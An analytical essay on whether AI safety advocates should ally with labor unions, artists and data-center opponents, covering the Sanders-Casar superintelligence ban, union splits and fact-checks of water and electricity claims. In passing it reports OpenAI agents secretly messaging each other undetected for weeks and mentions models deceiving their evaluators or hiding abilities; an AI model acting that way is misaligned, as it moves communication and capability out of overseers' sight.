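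The researchers ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or its potential benefits. They were then asked how worried they were about different risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about immediate harms. Every group worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

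In a statement from the University of Zurich, Gilardi said that the public debate shouldn't be "either-or". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, uses the result to argue that people should generally reject claims that one concern about AI distracts from another. The essay also criticizes Hoes for describing extinction fears as "sci-fi doom", a description that makes it unlikely the researchers set out to vindicate safety advocates.

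The experiments help the case for an alliance in one respect. A union or civil rights group may refuse to work with people who talk about extinction because it fears that its own members' problems will get less attention. Reading a few alarming headlines did not appear to have that effect in the experiments, and the sample was large enough that the researchers would probably have noticed it.

But safety advocates fear the opposite, that concern about water, bills and jobs will displace concern about extinction, and the main result doesn't address this. The public starts out much less concerned about existential risk, so that concern could be easier to displace. Researchers could test this directly by showing people a story about a town that blocked a data center and then measuring their support for rules on AI models. If support fell, Masley would have evidence for substitution.

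Survey participants can also rate two risks as very serious without having to choose between them, but a Senate committee that spends a month on electricity rates can't spend the same month on AI testing. Two worries that reinforce each other in the public can therefore still compete for time in Congress. The experiments also recorded reactions shortly after people read some headlines, not over years of bargaining on a bill.

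### A bill with safety at the center

On September 23, 2026, six months after the Moratorium Act, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled a bill aimed at AI itself, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In their summary of the bill, they don't mention electricity, water, wages or data center construction.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Cabinet department wrote safety rules, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public. The department would monitor frontier models at every stage, which would close the gap the Moratorium Act left for models in testing. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison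 for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek agreements to prevent superintelligence in other countries.

By September, events had made the safety argument easier to present alone. Sen. Bernie Sanders had relied mostly on predictions in March, but now he could point to incidents. His office's announcement of the bill, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the OpenAI agents sending each other tens of thousands of secret messages and noted that the company took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

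The bill also had different backers. Cappelletti names a safety researcher at OpenAI, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, and a Google DeepMind engineer, Swante Scholz, who called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Such backers can help a senator respond when a company calls the danger imaginary, but they don't bring many votes. The Alliance for Secure AI, which also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but asked for "a more measured approach" and declined to endorse the ban.

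Putting safety at the center didn't solve the problem of definitions either. The summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching humans is a much lower bar than most people mean by superintelligence. The bill also outlaws systems with any of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to deceive humans, modify their own functions or automate AI research.

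Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill's sponsors say current models can automate research, so by their own account it would ban AI that people already use. Criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Casar has said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, but it is hard to see which leading models would escape its list of traits. Some supporters of a pause might welcome so broad a ban, but the bill seems badly drafted if it reaches further than Casar intends, even though the demand behind it is clear.

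The ban is unlikely to pass Congress, and Casar has already suggested a shorter version. In an interview released on November 11, he called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought it might even attract some Republicans. A few days earlier, the nonprofit evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research.

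Sanders and his partners went from eight conditions in March to a single subject in September, and Casar may be down to one prohibition in the next Congress. A broad coalition can still form around one demand, as it did against Cruz's proposed ban on state AI laws. But that ban threatened something each group in the coalition already wanted to protect. A ban on recursive self-improvement would give a union little besides a possible delay in automation, so a union asked to spend money and members' time on it could reasonably want something in return.

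## What unions and artists want, and where they divide

A union's position on the AI buildout depends mostly on what its members do at work. Electricians and pipefitters build data centers, so they would lose jobs right away under a moratorium. Nurses, professors and actors have to work with AI or compete with it, and some of their unions would welcome a halt to construction. Safety advocates who want labor as an ally therefore have to choose between unions that are already fighting each other.

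### The unions that build data centers

Data centers account for only 2.3% of American construction spending, according to Jacobin, but they provide a large share of union work in a few places. Union officials estimate that data centers take up at least 40% of building trades members' hours around Columbus, Ohio, and at least half of the hours worked by an electricians' local near Washington, D.C. (Levy 2026, *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*). The new power plants that supply data centers also create jobs. A boilermakers' local in southwestern Pennsylvania that had recruited no apprentices for four years was putting together a class of more than 200.

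By a rough calculation, a one-year national halt to data center construction would postpone about 100,000 person-years of union work, not counting work on power plants. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the think tank CSIS, uses a figure of about five person-years of skilled labor for each megawatt of new data center capacity. SemiAnalysis expects America to add 62 gigawatts in 2028, which would take about 310,000 person-years at that rate. The calculation assumes that union members would do a third of that work, which is roughly their share of commercial construction.

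Jason Shedlock, who heads the building trades council in Maine, says construction "is about a string of temporary jobs", in response to critics who often dismiss these construction jobs as temporary. A pause that seems short to a safety advocate could leave an electrician out of work for a year.

The unions secure the work through project labor agreements. Typically, the developer accepts set wages and conditions and hires through union halls, and the unions promise not to strike until the project is finished. North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), a federation of 14 trades, signed an agreement with OpenAI and Oracle for their Stargate campus in Saline Township, Michigan, the project that residents had tried to stop. In NABTU's *North America’s Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement*, Governor Gretchen Whitmer promised local people 2,500 construction jobs.

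AI companies get political help in return. NABTU and OpenAI's apprenticeship partnership also covers "policy development" and "project entitlement", which means getting permits. Union members now attend council meetings to support data centers, and sometimes nobody else speaks in favor.

Unions have helped the data center industry fight regulation in state legislatures. Plautz (2026), in *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*, reports that union opposition helped defeat bills regulating data centers in Illinois and Pennsylvania. In Maine, unions supported a bill to study possible restrictions until lawmakers added a temporary ban. In Colorado, State Senator Cathy Kipp added tax incentives to a bill on clean energy for data centers to win over labor. Unions still opposed the bill, and Kipp pulled it.

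Construction unions support some regulation but object to rules that would reduce or delay construction. NABTU (2026) praised a Senate bill with labor standards for data center construction, and the Laborers' union, LIUNA (2026), called Pennsylvania's tighter rules a national model. In May the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) told its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any ban. When Representative Frank Pallone endorsed a national moratorium in July, the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, UA, responded within a day with *Rep. Pallone Pushes Data Center Moratorium; GP McManus Responds* (2026).

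Mark McManus, that union's president, argues that refusing the work would achieve nothing because "the data centers would still be getting built". This is probably true of a single local, since a developer could hire nonunion workers or go to another state, but it is less convincing for the whole union. McManus also says the union's members work on more than 90% of the country's data center projects, and technology companies say they need hundreds of thousands more skilled workers. If the union's members all refused, many projects would be late.

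Some members are less enthusiastic than their leaders. Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026) draws on interviews with members of nine locals that build data centers. A steward in California described 58-hour weeks on an overcrowded Amazon site. An apprentice in Columbus said there were almost no experienced electricians to train newcomers. Both used false names because union officers don't want members to criticize the projects publicly. Others feared higher electricity bills, or that their neighbors would come to hate the union. Labor Notes sympathizes with dissident members and didn't choose a representative sample, but it also found a few top officers starting to compromise.

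Safety advocates could still work with these unions on other issues. The building trades object to bans on construction, and a law requiring OpenAI to test its models wouldn't take work away from electricians. But a safety group that campaigns for a moratorium gives the electricians' union a new reason to fight the group.

### The unions that work alongside AI

National Nurses United has endorsed Sanders's Moratorium Act, mainly because of how hospitals are using AI. In its *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the union accuses employers of using untested systems for staffing, patient monitoring, care plans and worker surveillance. It fears that hospitals will replace nurses or leave them with less skilled jobs, and that patients will get worse care. Some of its contracts already bar managers from using AI in place of a nurse's clinical judgment.

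The nurses also cite water, pollution and electricity costs, but they describe the moratorium as "a pause on A.I. development" that would give them time to win legal protections. This is much closer to safety advocates' view of a moratorium than the arguments in a typical town's zoning dispute are. The nurses also repeat the bill's condition that AI products must not threaten "the future of humanity", though nearly all their own examples come from hospitals.

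The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) joined them. In its endorsement, the AAUP objects that university administrators are signing expensive contracts with AI companies that can't say what their products are for. Its other complaints include lost jobs, heavier workloads, unreliable output and the theft of intellectual property. It wants a pause "to ensure the safety of local communities and humanity", but its argument is about democracy and the power of technology companies, not losing control of an AI system.

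Both unions have started organizing with opponents of data centers. National Nurses United (2026) announced a joint press conference in Raleigh that July with professors, public service workers and the North Carolina Data Center Network, where nurses would call for a moratorium. In *Everybody Hates Data Centers*, Messersmith-Glavin describes how the graduate employees' union at the University of Michigan is fighting a planned data center for Los Alamos National Laboratory. The site is in the same county as the Stargate campus that the building trades are putting up.

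Few national unions have gone as far as the nurses and professors. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) reports that about half a dozen union leaders stood beside Sanders in April when he called for a moratorium, but only the nurses and the flight attendants explicitly supported a slowdown. By June the flight attendants still hadn't formally endorsed the bill. AFSCME, which represents public employees, was even more cautious. Its *Data Centers* (2026), a resolution from its August convention, asks affiliates to "consider supporting" state and local moratoriums as appropriate. It also asks for prevailing wages and registered apprenticeships on any data center that goes ahead.

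### Unions that want rules but no moratorium

The AFL-CIO has to represent both sides, since its 65 unions include the electricians and the nurses. Its president, Liz Shuler, sounds much like a safety advocate when she calls the race to advance AI without guardrails "reckless and dangerous" in Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). But the federation has not endorsed a moratorium. At its June convention, delegates instead adopted the resolution *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow* (2026), in which they demand union labor at every stage of a data center's life, from making the parts to running the building. They also demand that operators pay their fair share of taxes and of energy and water costs.

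In the same resolution, the federation promises to stop "Big Tech billionaires" from releasing "untested and potentially dangerous technologies". It can hold these positions because it treats the construction of data centers and the use of AI as separate subjects. Many safety advocates also separate the two when they ask for model regulation. Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, said the resolution fell short.

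Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, appeared with Sanders when he called for the moratorium but said afterward, "We did not call for the moratorium." The union defers to the AFL-CIO on that question. But it signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, so at least one large union found it easier to join safety advocates in a statement about AI than to join a campaign against data centers.

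The Teamsters, who left the AFL-CIO in 2005, worry more specifically about driving jobs, which many of their members hold. Their president, Sean O'Brien, wants to keep robotaxis and autonomous trucks off the road unless a human "safety operator" is on board. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) quotes a Teamsters vice president who says the whole point of a robotaxi is to get rid of the driver. The companies reply that machines will crash less often than people do, so keeping human drivers will lead to more deaths. A safety operator could take over from a faulty truck, but requiring one would not address the risk from a dangerous model in a laboratory.

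The Teamsters have been more useful to safety advocates in defending states' power to regulate. Their campaign letter, *Stop the Big Tech Power Grab*, warned that a federal ban on state AI laws would end the union's work on autonomous vehicles, surveillance and hiring. When O'Brien urged senators in 2025 to strike down an "AI moratorium", he meant the ban on state laws, not a pause on AI.

Some people on the left think unions can't keep avoiding a choice about data centers. In Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), the organizer Stephen Lerner urges the labor movement to side with the opponents now. That would bring the moratorium campaign a lot of members and money. But the building trades already have the contracts, and they probably won't give them up just because other unions have voted for a resolution.

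### The Keystone XL precedent

Labor and environmental groups have had a similar conflict. In 2006 the United Steelworkers and the Sierra Club founded the BlueGreen Alliance to campaign for clean energy jobs, and the Laborers' union later joined. A Canadian company planned the Keystone XL pipeline to carry oil from Alberta toward Gulf Coast refineries. It signed a project labor agreement with several construction unions, including the Laborers. Environmental groups opposed the pipeline because of its climate effects.

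President Obama rejected the company's application in January 2012, and several other unions in the BlueGreen Alliance supported the decision. The Laborers quit the alliance two days later. Their president said fellow unions had lined up with "job killers". The alliance itself hadn't taken a position on the pipeline.

The State Department later estimated that building Keystone XL would provide about 3,900 person-years of construction work. CSIS puts the figure for a single one-gigawatt data center campus at about 5,000. If losing the pipeline was enough to make a union leave an alliance, a national halt to data centers would put far more strain on any coalition that included the building trades.

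The BlueGreen Alliance survived, though, and relations improved when climate policy began to offer construction workers benefits. According to Common Dreams (2017), the AFL-CIO unanimously adopted a resolution on climate change and union jobs in 2017. In 2022, the BlueGreen Alliance helped campaign for the Inflation Reduction Act, which gave much larger tax credits to clean energy developers who paid prevailing wages and hired apprentices. The dispute over the pipeline continued until 2021, when President Biden revoked its permit and the company abandoned the project.

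An alliance with labor can last for years if its organizers are prepared to lose members over a particular project, and it does better when its policies create work. That is harder to do with AI safety policies. A wind farm that replaces a coal plant needs people to build it, but a safety test creates very few jobs for pipefitters. Todd Vachon, who studies labor at Rutgers University, thinks the division over AI is more direct than the one over climate because "the actual technology is the threat" to other workers' jobs.

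The closest equivalent to those tax credits might be a conditional permit. A state could allow a union-built data center if its operator reports how many chips it contains and lets inspectors check for large training runs. Construction workers would keep their jobs and safety advocates would get information they badly want. But residents who object to the building would get nothing, and they make up most of the coalition that safety advocates are thinking of joining.

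### What artists ask for

Artists and performers have four main demands about AI. They want companies to ask for consent before using their work, voice or face, and to pay for the use. They also want limits on digital replicas (computer-generated copies of a real person's voice or appearance) and want copyright to cover the material companies use to train AI models.

Hollywood's unions won some of this in 2023. After striking for nearly four months, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA got a contract that requires studios to describe how they will use a performer's digital replica, get the performer's consent and pay for it. The writers' contract doesn't stop studios from using AI, but they can't require writers to use it or treat its output as a writer's work.

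The AFL-CIO supports the artists' demands, arguing that copyright matters to ordinary members because many creative workers' pay, health insurance and pensions depend on sales and licensing of the works they helped to make. If an AI company can copy those works without paying and sell a substitute, a camera operator may lose health coverage. The federation also backs the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill against unauthorized replicas.

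An AI company could meet all four demands and still build a dangerous model. Even if it licensed every novel, song and film in its training data, paid everyone fairly and never copied a voice without permission, its model could still learn biology from licensed textbooks and hacking from code used with its owners' permission. Developers also train models by setting them problems and rewarding success, which requires very little creative work from artists. That training could teach a model to deceive the people checking its work without infringing anyone's copyright.

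Paying artists might slow a company down by making training more expensive, but probably not by much. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, a record for a copyright case, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That is about 0.2% of what Schneier estimates American companies are spending on data center infrastructure in 2026. A strict right to refuse would be a bigger obstacle than a fee, because a company couldn't override a refusal by paying. But it could still train on material from people who agreed, or on text generated by other models.

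Licensing could also give artists a reason to want the industry to grow. If a union's pension fund received a share of AI revenue, a pause would cost its members money, much as the electricians would lose work. That is no reason for artists to turn down the money, but safety advocates shouldn't assume that artists who oppose AI companies today will still oppose them once they are paid.

### An actors' union and a safety bill

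Despite these differences, SAG-AFTRA has supported a bill that was almost entirely about catastrophic risk. California's SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to plan against harms such as mass casualties and be able to shut their models down. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, but it did not address replicas, copyright or pay.

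In September 2024 SAG-AFTRA wrote to Governor Newsom and urged him to sign the bill. The union argued that lawmakers had a responsibility to protect the public as well as its members, and described the bill as a reasonable first step. More than 125 actors, directors and other entertainment figures followed with their own open letter, which gave the bill a kind of publicity that its academic supporters couldn't.

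On September 17 Newsom went to SAG-AFTRA's headquarters and signed two bills the union had wanted. One restricted contracts that let studios replace a performer with a digital replica, and the other required an estate's permission to replicate a dead performer. Twelve days later he vetoed SB 1047, saying it regulated models by size and cost and could give the public a false sense of security.

The actors' support for SB 1047 seems to have been sincere, but Newsom could reject it and still sign the replica bills they wanted. Their letter also committed them to very little, since they didn't make the replica bills conditional on the safety bill or threaten to campaign against him. Such letters are useful, but a union would be a much more valuable ally if it turned down a good deal for its own members until the governor signed a safety bill, which few unions could justify to their dues-paying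 members.

Cooperation continued after the veto. Artists' groups and safety groups both opposed the federal bans on state AI laws in 2025, and SAG-AFTRA later signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Safety advocates have also begun to support labor's demands. In July 2025 the AI Now Institute helped launch the People's AI Action Plan, whose roughly 90 members included groups representing teachers and professors, as well as the Writers Guild of America East. The Future of Life Institute and PauseAI were not members. By May 2026, the Future of Life Institute had signed a letter urging Congress to put workers at the center of AI legislation, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*. It signed after the letter had gone to Congress, so it probably had little say in the text.

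### Where the demands overlap

The table sorts the main demands by their likely effect on catastrophic risk.

| Group | Could also reduce catastrophic risk | Neutral | Could conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building trades | None in their main demands on data centers | Apprenticeships, union hiring, prevailing wages | Opposition to moratoriums |
| National Nurses United | Proof of safety before release; nurses' authority over AI; a data center pause | Staffing levels, patient privacy | None obvious |
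| AAUP | A data center pause; democratic control of AI | Limits on university AI contracts, intellectual property | None obvious |
| AFL-CIO | Testing, liability, whistleblower protection, human review | Job training, privacy, copyright | Support for union-built data centers |
| Teamsters | Keeping states free to regulate AI | Safety operators in vehicles, limits on surveillance | None obvious |
| SAG-AFTRA and other artists | Support for SB 1047 | Consent, pay, limits on replicas, copyright | Licensing income that grows with AI sales |

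The AFL-CIO has the most promising list of demands, although it doesn't support a moratorium. Its *AI in the Workplace* calls for three measures that a safety group could endorse: testing of AI systems by developers and employers before and during use, legal penalties when systems harm workers or the public, and whistleblower protection for anyone who reports AI harm or misuse.

But the federation mostly has workplaces in mind. A test that shows whether hiring software discriminates won't show whether a frontier model can help someone make a biological weapon. Like the Moratorium Act, testing "before use" also misses models still in development. Safety advocates would have to ask for different, earlier tests and persuade unions to support them.

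Liability has a different weakness. The threat of a lawsuit can make a company careful about harms it could afford to pay for. But no company could compensate the victims of a catastrophe, and after the worst kind no one would be alive to sue. Liability would help more if it also covered smaller incidents that served as warnings, or if the law required companies to carry insurance.

The two camps also mean different things by human oversight. Unions want a person to review automated decisions about workers' pay or dismissal, and want workers to be able to override AI when lives are at stake. These rights would not stop a highly capable system from deceiving its developers, but they could help with the slower danger Masley describes, in which society comes to depend on AI processes that nobody can follow. For example, a nurse who keeps the authority and skill to overrule a machine preserves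 some human control within one hospital.

Of the demands labor already makes, whistleblower protection is probably the best one for safety advocates to support, because it needs the least adapting to their goals. A law that protected any worker who reported a dangerous use of AI would cover a nurse who saw a system miss a patient's infection. If lawmakers wrote it broadly enough, it could also cover a researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI who saw a model hide its abilities. Construction unions would have no obvious reason to object.

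### Paying for people to bargain over data

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that journalists, scientists, artists and others who produce information should negotiate together over how AI companies use it. They ask safety advocates to fund and advocate for this new kind of labor organizing.

The proposal starts from a familiar problem in economics, that copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price toward zero, however much it cost to produce. AI makes this worse because a company can extract the value from millions of articles without paying most of their authors. The profits go to whoever has the capital to use the information on a large scale. Vincent and colleagues call the extreme case a "capital singularity", in which a few people or AI systems control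 most wealth and information.

To prevent this, producers would pool their work in joint ventures and let trusted representatives bargain for them. The representatives could ask for money, limits on use, and reports on how a company used the data. Employees can already bargain through a union, but freelancers and separate businesses that agree on a price risk breaking antitrust law. The proposal therefore asks regulators to declare such arrangements legal.

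Vincent and colleagues also argue that bargaining would produce information about safety. Companies that had to negotiate over their data would know more about what went into their models and could better predict harms. Regular contact with representatives of the people who supply the data would make the companies somewhat more accountable. Groups that kept information private could use it to test models on material that wasn't in their training data.

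The last point is the strongest. A model trained on a test's questions can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure, so evaluators need fresh material. But they can write secret tests themselves, or pay experts to write them, without organizing a profession. Virologists and security agencies, rather than novelists, hold the private knowledge relevant to the most dangerous abilities. Even with excellent questions, evaluators still need access to the model, which a data contract would provide only if the representatives insisted on it.

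Unions and artists may not have the leverage to demand safety reports from AI companies. The companies already have much of the public internet, and courts may not make them give it back. If creators license their work jointly, one defector can undersell the rest. Even a strong group would have to decide how much money its members should give up in exchange for a safety report. Journalists who have lost half their income will probably take the money, just as the actors accepted the replica bills.

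Vincent and colleagues say the proposal would also lead to more capable AI, because better-paid producers would supply better data. Many safety advocates would see that as a drawback, since they want to slow the race. Large payments for data could also favor the richest companies, because small competitors might not be able to afford them, and so increase the concentration of power that the plan is meant to reduce.

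The case for bargaining is stronger if the main worry is that a few companies will end up with most of the world's wealth. Bargaining is a slow and indirect way to learn about dangerous models, and the proposal includes no example of a data agreement that has revealed a safety problem. The people who know most about those problems work at the AI companies, so a safety funder who wanted that information would probably do better to pay for those employees' lawyers or help them form their own union.

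## Whether allies' false claims would cost safety researchers their credibility

Safety advocates can negotiate with a union over which demands to make, but they can't compromise on whether a statistic is true. Many opponents of data centers give water or electricity bills as their reason, and some of the figures they cite are wrong by a factor of hundreds. An alliance would associate safety advocates with those figures while they are trying to convince the public that AI could kill everyone. Three of the best-known claims are false as usually repeated, though each grew out of a real estimate or problem.

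### A bottle of water for every email

Many people believe that a chatbot uses a bottle of water each time it answers. The claim grew out of *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which estimated that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, consumed 500 milliliters of water for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length responses. The American average was about 17 milliliters per response. Only 2.2 milliliters of that cooled the data center, and power plants consumed the rest while generating electricity.

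In September 2024 The Washington Post published a figure about 30 times higher, which Shaolei Ren, one of those researchers, had calculated for the newer GPT-4. Within days Crouse (2024), in *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle*, reported 519 milliliters of water for a 100-word email, and many other outlets did the same.

The Post assumed that writing the email took 140 watt-hours. Masley, in *I might have found the specific way*, says Ren never explained that number and offers a plausible reconstruction. Ren seems to have taken an estimate for a model with 70 billion parameters and multiplied it by about 26, because GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion. But GPT-4 probably used only about 280 billion at a time, and the underlying measurements came from a less efficient setup than AI companies use. Masley concludes that the bottle figure was 50 to 250 times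 too high.

Ren told Knowable Magazine that the estimate is outdated because models have become more efficient. But if Masley's reconstruction is right, the figure was already wrong when the Post printed it.

Google later measured its own chatbot's water use. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the median text prompt to Gemini consumed 0.26 milliliters, or about five drops. This includes cooling but not training or the water that power plants use. The prompt also took 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, and generating that would use about 0.75 milliliters more at Li and colleagues' American average, for a total of around one milliliter. Google has an interest in reporting a low number, but even the 45 milliliters that the French company Mistral reported for a typical answer from its own chatbot is less than a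 tenth of a bottle.

But safety advocates shouldn't start saying that AI uses five drops of water, because an agent calls its model many times during a task and rereads a growing amount of text. *TokWatt* (2026), a database of AI energy estimates, puts one delegated coding task at 150 watt-hours. By the Post's method, that task would use slightly more than a bottle of water. The estimate is based on two people's own records and ranges from 60 to 290 watt-hours. Still, a bottle of water, which was an absurd figure for an email in 2024, may be about right for a coding task in 2026.

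### Dry taps in Newton County

People who say that data centers take towns' water often mention Newton County, Georgia. *Their water taps ran dry when Meta built next door*, Tan's New York Times article, describes how Beverly and Jeff Morris's taps failed after Meta began building a data center 1,000 feet away in 2018. The Morrises have a private well, and sediment clogged their pipes. The trouble started years before Meta finished the project, and Jeff Morris suspected that the construction had caused it. Masley complains that anyone who read only the headline would think the data center's cooling system had used up the water.

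He may be right, but nobody has proved it. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the Morrises and three other families sued Meta in September 2026, alleging that tree clearing, blasting and excavation had filled their well water with silt. Meta says a study it commissioned found that groundwater flows away from their properties. The local development authority didn't study the wells before construction, so there may be no good record of what the water was like then.

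Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez expressed more certainty at a congressional hearing, where she held up a jar of what she said was the family's muddy water and told an official that the only difference between it and clean water was a data center. If the families win, the cause will be digging and blasting, which a large warehouse might also have required.

Newton County does have a water problem. The head of the county's water authority told Tan that Meta uses about 10% of the county's water. Nine more companies had applied to build data centers there, and some wanted as much as 6 million gallons a day, more than the whole county was using. "We just don't have the water," he said. In The Dalles, a city of 16,000 in Oregon, Google's data centers used roughly a quarter of the city's water in 2021, according to Fortune (2026). Neither report describes a public supply running dry, but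 a small utility with one very large customer has less to spare in a drought.

Data centers' small share of national water use can obscure the demands they place on local utilities. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses government and utility records to project that data centers will account for 0.6% to 1.1% of the water American public systems withdraw in 2030, if they keep using water as intensively as in 2024. But evaporative cooling needs the most water on the hottest days, when a data center often uses six times its daily average and sometimes more than ten times. Utilities have to build pipes and treatment plants that can meet that peak demand. Surplus water in Michigan doesn't help Georgia, because moving it that far is expensive.

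Water use also depends on the cooling equipment. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes a data center with closed-loop cooling that evaporates no water on site, so all its water use happens at power plants. Such cooling can take more electricity, which may make it a poor choice where rain is plentiful and the grid is strained.

Careful researchers can produce very different numbers because so much depends on place and design. Masanet (2026) reviewed 31 studies in *Estimating data center water use* and showed that ordinary differences in study design could change an estimate of American data centers' water use about 24-fold. A safety advocate who checks an ally's figure will sometimes find that it is merely at the high end of a legitimate range.

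### The 267% electricity bill

In June 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that people living near a large data center had seen their electricity bills rise by "as much as 267%" in five years. McCullough (2026), in *How much have data centers increased electricity prices?*, rated the claim Mostly False for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The number came from a Bloomberg analysis of the wholesale prices that utilities pay power producers at particular points on the grid. Wholesale prices affect only the supply part of a household bill, usually 30% to 50% of the total, and utilities often spread the cost over all their customers. Masley adds that the 267% came from a point near a New York nuclear plant that had recently closed.

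An honest campaigner could easily have made this mistake, even after looking up the figure. CBS News and Fortune also described it as an increase in consumers' bills, and AllSides (2025) carried a fact brief with the same error from a network of newsrooms that responds to online claims.

Data centers have still made electricity more expensive in some places. PJM runs the grid in all or parts of 13 states and Washington, D.C. Its independent market monitor found that current and projected data center demand added $9.3 billion, or 174%, to what the region paid to have enough power plants available in 2025–26. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimates that recent increases in these payments cost households in some parts of the region as much as $20 to $30 a month, Common Dreams reports.

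The evidence is weaker for the country as a whole. Residential electricity prices rose 74% in Maryland over five years, but they also rose 73% in Maine, which is outside PJM and has few data centers. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also blame equipment costs, an aging grid and clean energy requirements. Masley argues in *Data centers & electricity* that data centers hadn't raised the average American household's bill at all as of 2025.

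Supporters of the buildout get numbers wrong too. In July 2026 President Trump said the AI industry needed more energy than the entire country produces. *Data centers need a lot of energy* (Jacobson, 2026) cites projections that data centers will account for 9% to 25% of American electricity demand in various years between 2028 and 2050.

### Turbines in Memphis

Other complaints don't depend on a misread number. People in Memphis have objected to air pollution from the gas turbines that power Colossus, xAI's data center. Turbines like these emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Even Masley calls the Memphis case one of the biggest real problems at any data center built in the last few years.

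Other towns could soon have the same complaint. Han and colleagues note that developers are increasingly building their own power plants, usually gas-fired, because the grid can't supply enough electricity.

Memphis is also a rare case in which neighbors object to a campus that trains frontier models. A safety group could support them without endorsing any doubtful statistic, and it would be opposing a company it already worries about.

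### What a false statistic could cost

Masley's case for correcting allies begins with how strange the safety message sounds. Advocates ask people to believe that machines might overpower humanity within their lifetimes. Most listeners can't check that, and many suspect a trick by technology companies. But they can check whether an email uses a bottle of water, and they can reasonably judge an advocate's honesty on that claim before deciding whether to believe the warning about AI.

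Listeners have particular reason to be suspicious of safety advocates, because people with extreme beliefs often use those beliefs to excuse breaking ordinary rules. An advocate who thinks humanity's survival is at stake might feel that a little exaggeration about data centers' water use is forgivable. A listener who notices the exaggeration may decide that the extinction warning is exaggerated too, or that the advocate no longer cares what critics say.

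Masley also expects bad statistics to attract the wrong people. AI safety involves judging arguments about a technology that doesn't exist yet, with little evidence. Someone who joined because of the bottle-of-water statistic and refuses to question it will probably be bad at that. If enough such people join, the movement's thinking will get worse, even if outsiders never notice that the statistic is wrong.

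Masley's last worry is about public debate in general. If safety advocates win people over with tricks, others with equally sincere fears will do the same. He imagines people in the 1930s who have just realized that nuclear weapons are possible. They would have needed to argue openly and change their minds as they learned more, which is difficult once everyone has taken sides.

Most of this argument is about spreading falsehoods rather than working with people who believe them. Masley says no safety group he knows of uses the bad statistics, and he doesn't want anyone to shun people who fell for them. The argument counts against an alliance only if the public will hold one partner responsible for what another says.

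Masley relies on reasoning and personal experience to argue that allies' false claims would cost safety researchers their credibility. He describes a discussion of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has many members who work on AI safety. A panelist asked whether the movement was "just hopping on the AI bandwagon". Masley had been worried about AI since 2016, and the question convinced him that most people saw safety advocates as part of a vague backlash against ChatGPT. His experience is a reason for advocates to explain who they are, but it doesn't show that anyone trusted them less because of someone else's false claim.

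Ren's experience suggests that officials can be forgiving. His name is attached to the bottle figure, perhaps the most widely repeated error about AI and the environment, yet he was advising Vermont legislators in February 2026 (Ren, 2026, *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers*). If they would listen to the source of the figure, they might also listen to a safety group whose ally had repeated it. But Ren is a specialist with years of research behind him, and the legislators may not have known about the dispute.

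The damage probably depends on the audience, since engineers and congressional staff are more likely than most people to know that a figure is wrong. A good experiment would compare trust in a safety group that corrected its partner's false claim with trust in one that kept quiet.

### Useless or dangerous

Disagreeing about whether AI works would strain an alliance more than correcting a statistic. Some opponents think AI is useless or a fraud. Masley associates this view with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, an influential 2021 paper that portrays language models as systems that string words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Critics in this tradition point out that people who fear extinction from AI and people who sell it both assume it is very capable, so warnings about superintelligence sound to them like advertising.

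A more careful version of their case is that AI isn't worth the water it uses. WIRED (2025) suggests this is why people who happily eat a burger, which takes more than 400 gallons of water to produce, get angry about chatbots. Jonathan Koomey, who studies computing's use of resources, thinks the argument is ultimately about the value of the service. Golf course owners also use a lot of water, but they aren't winning favors from the White House while promising to put most of us out of work.

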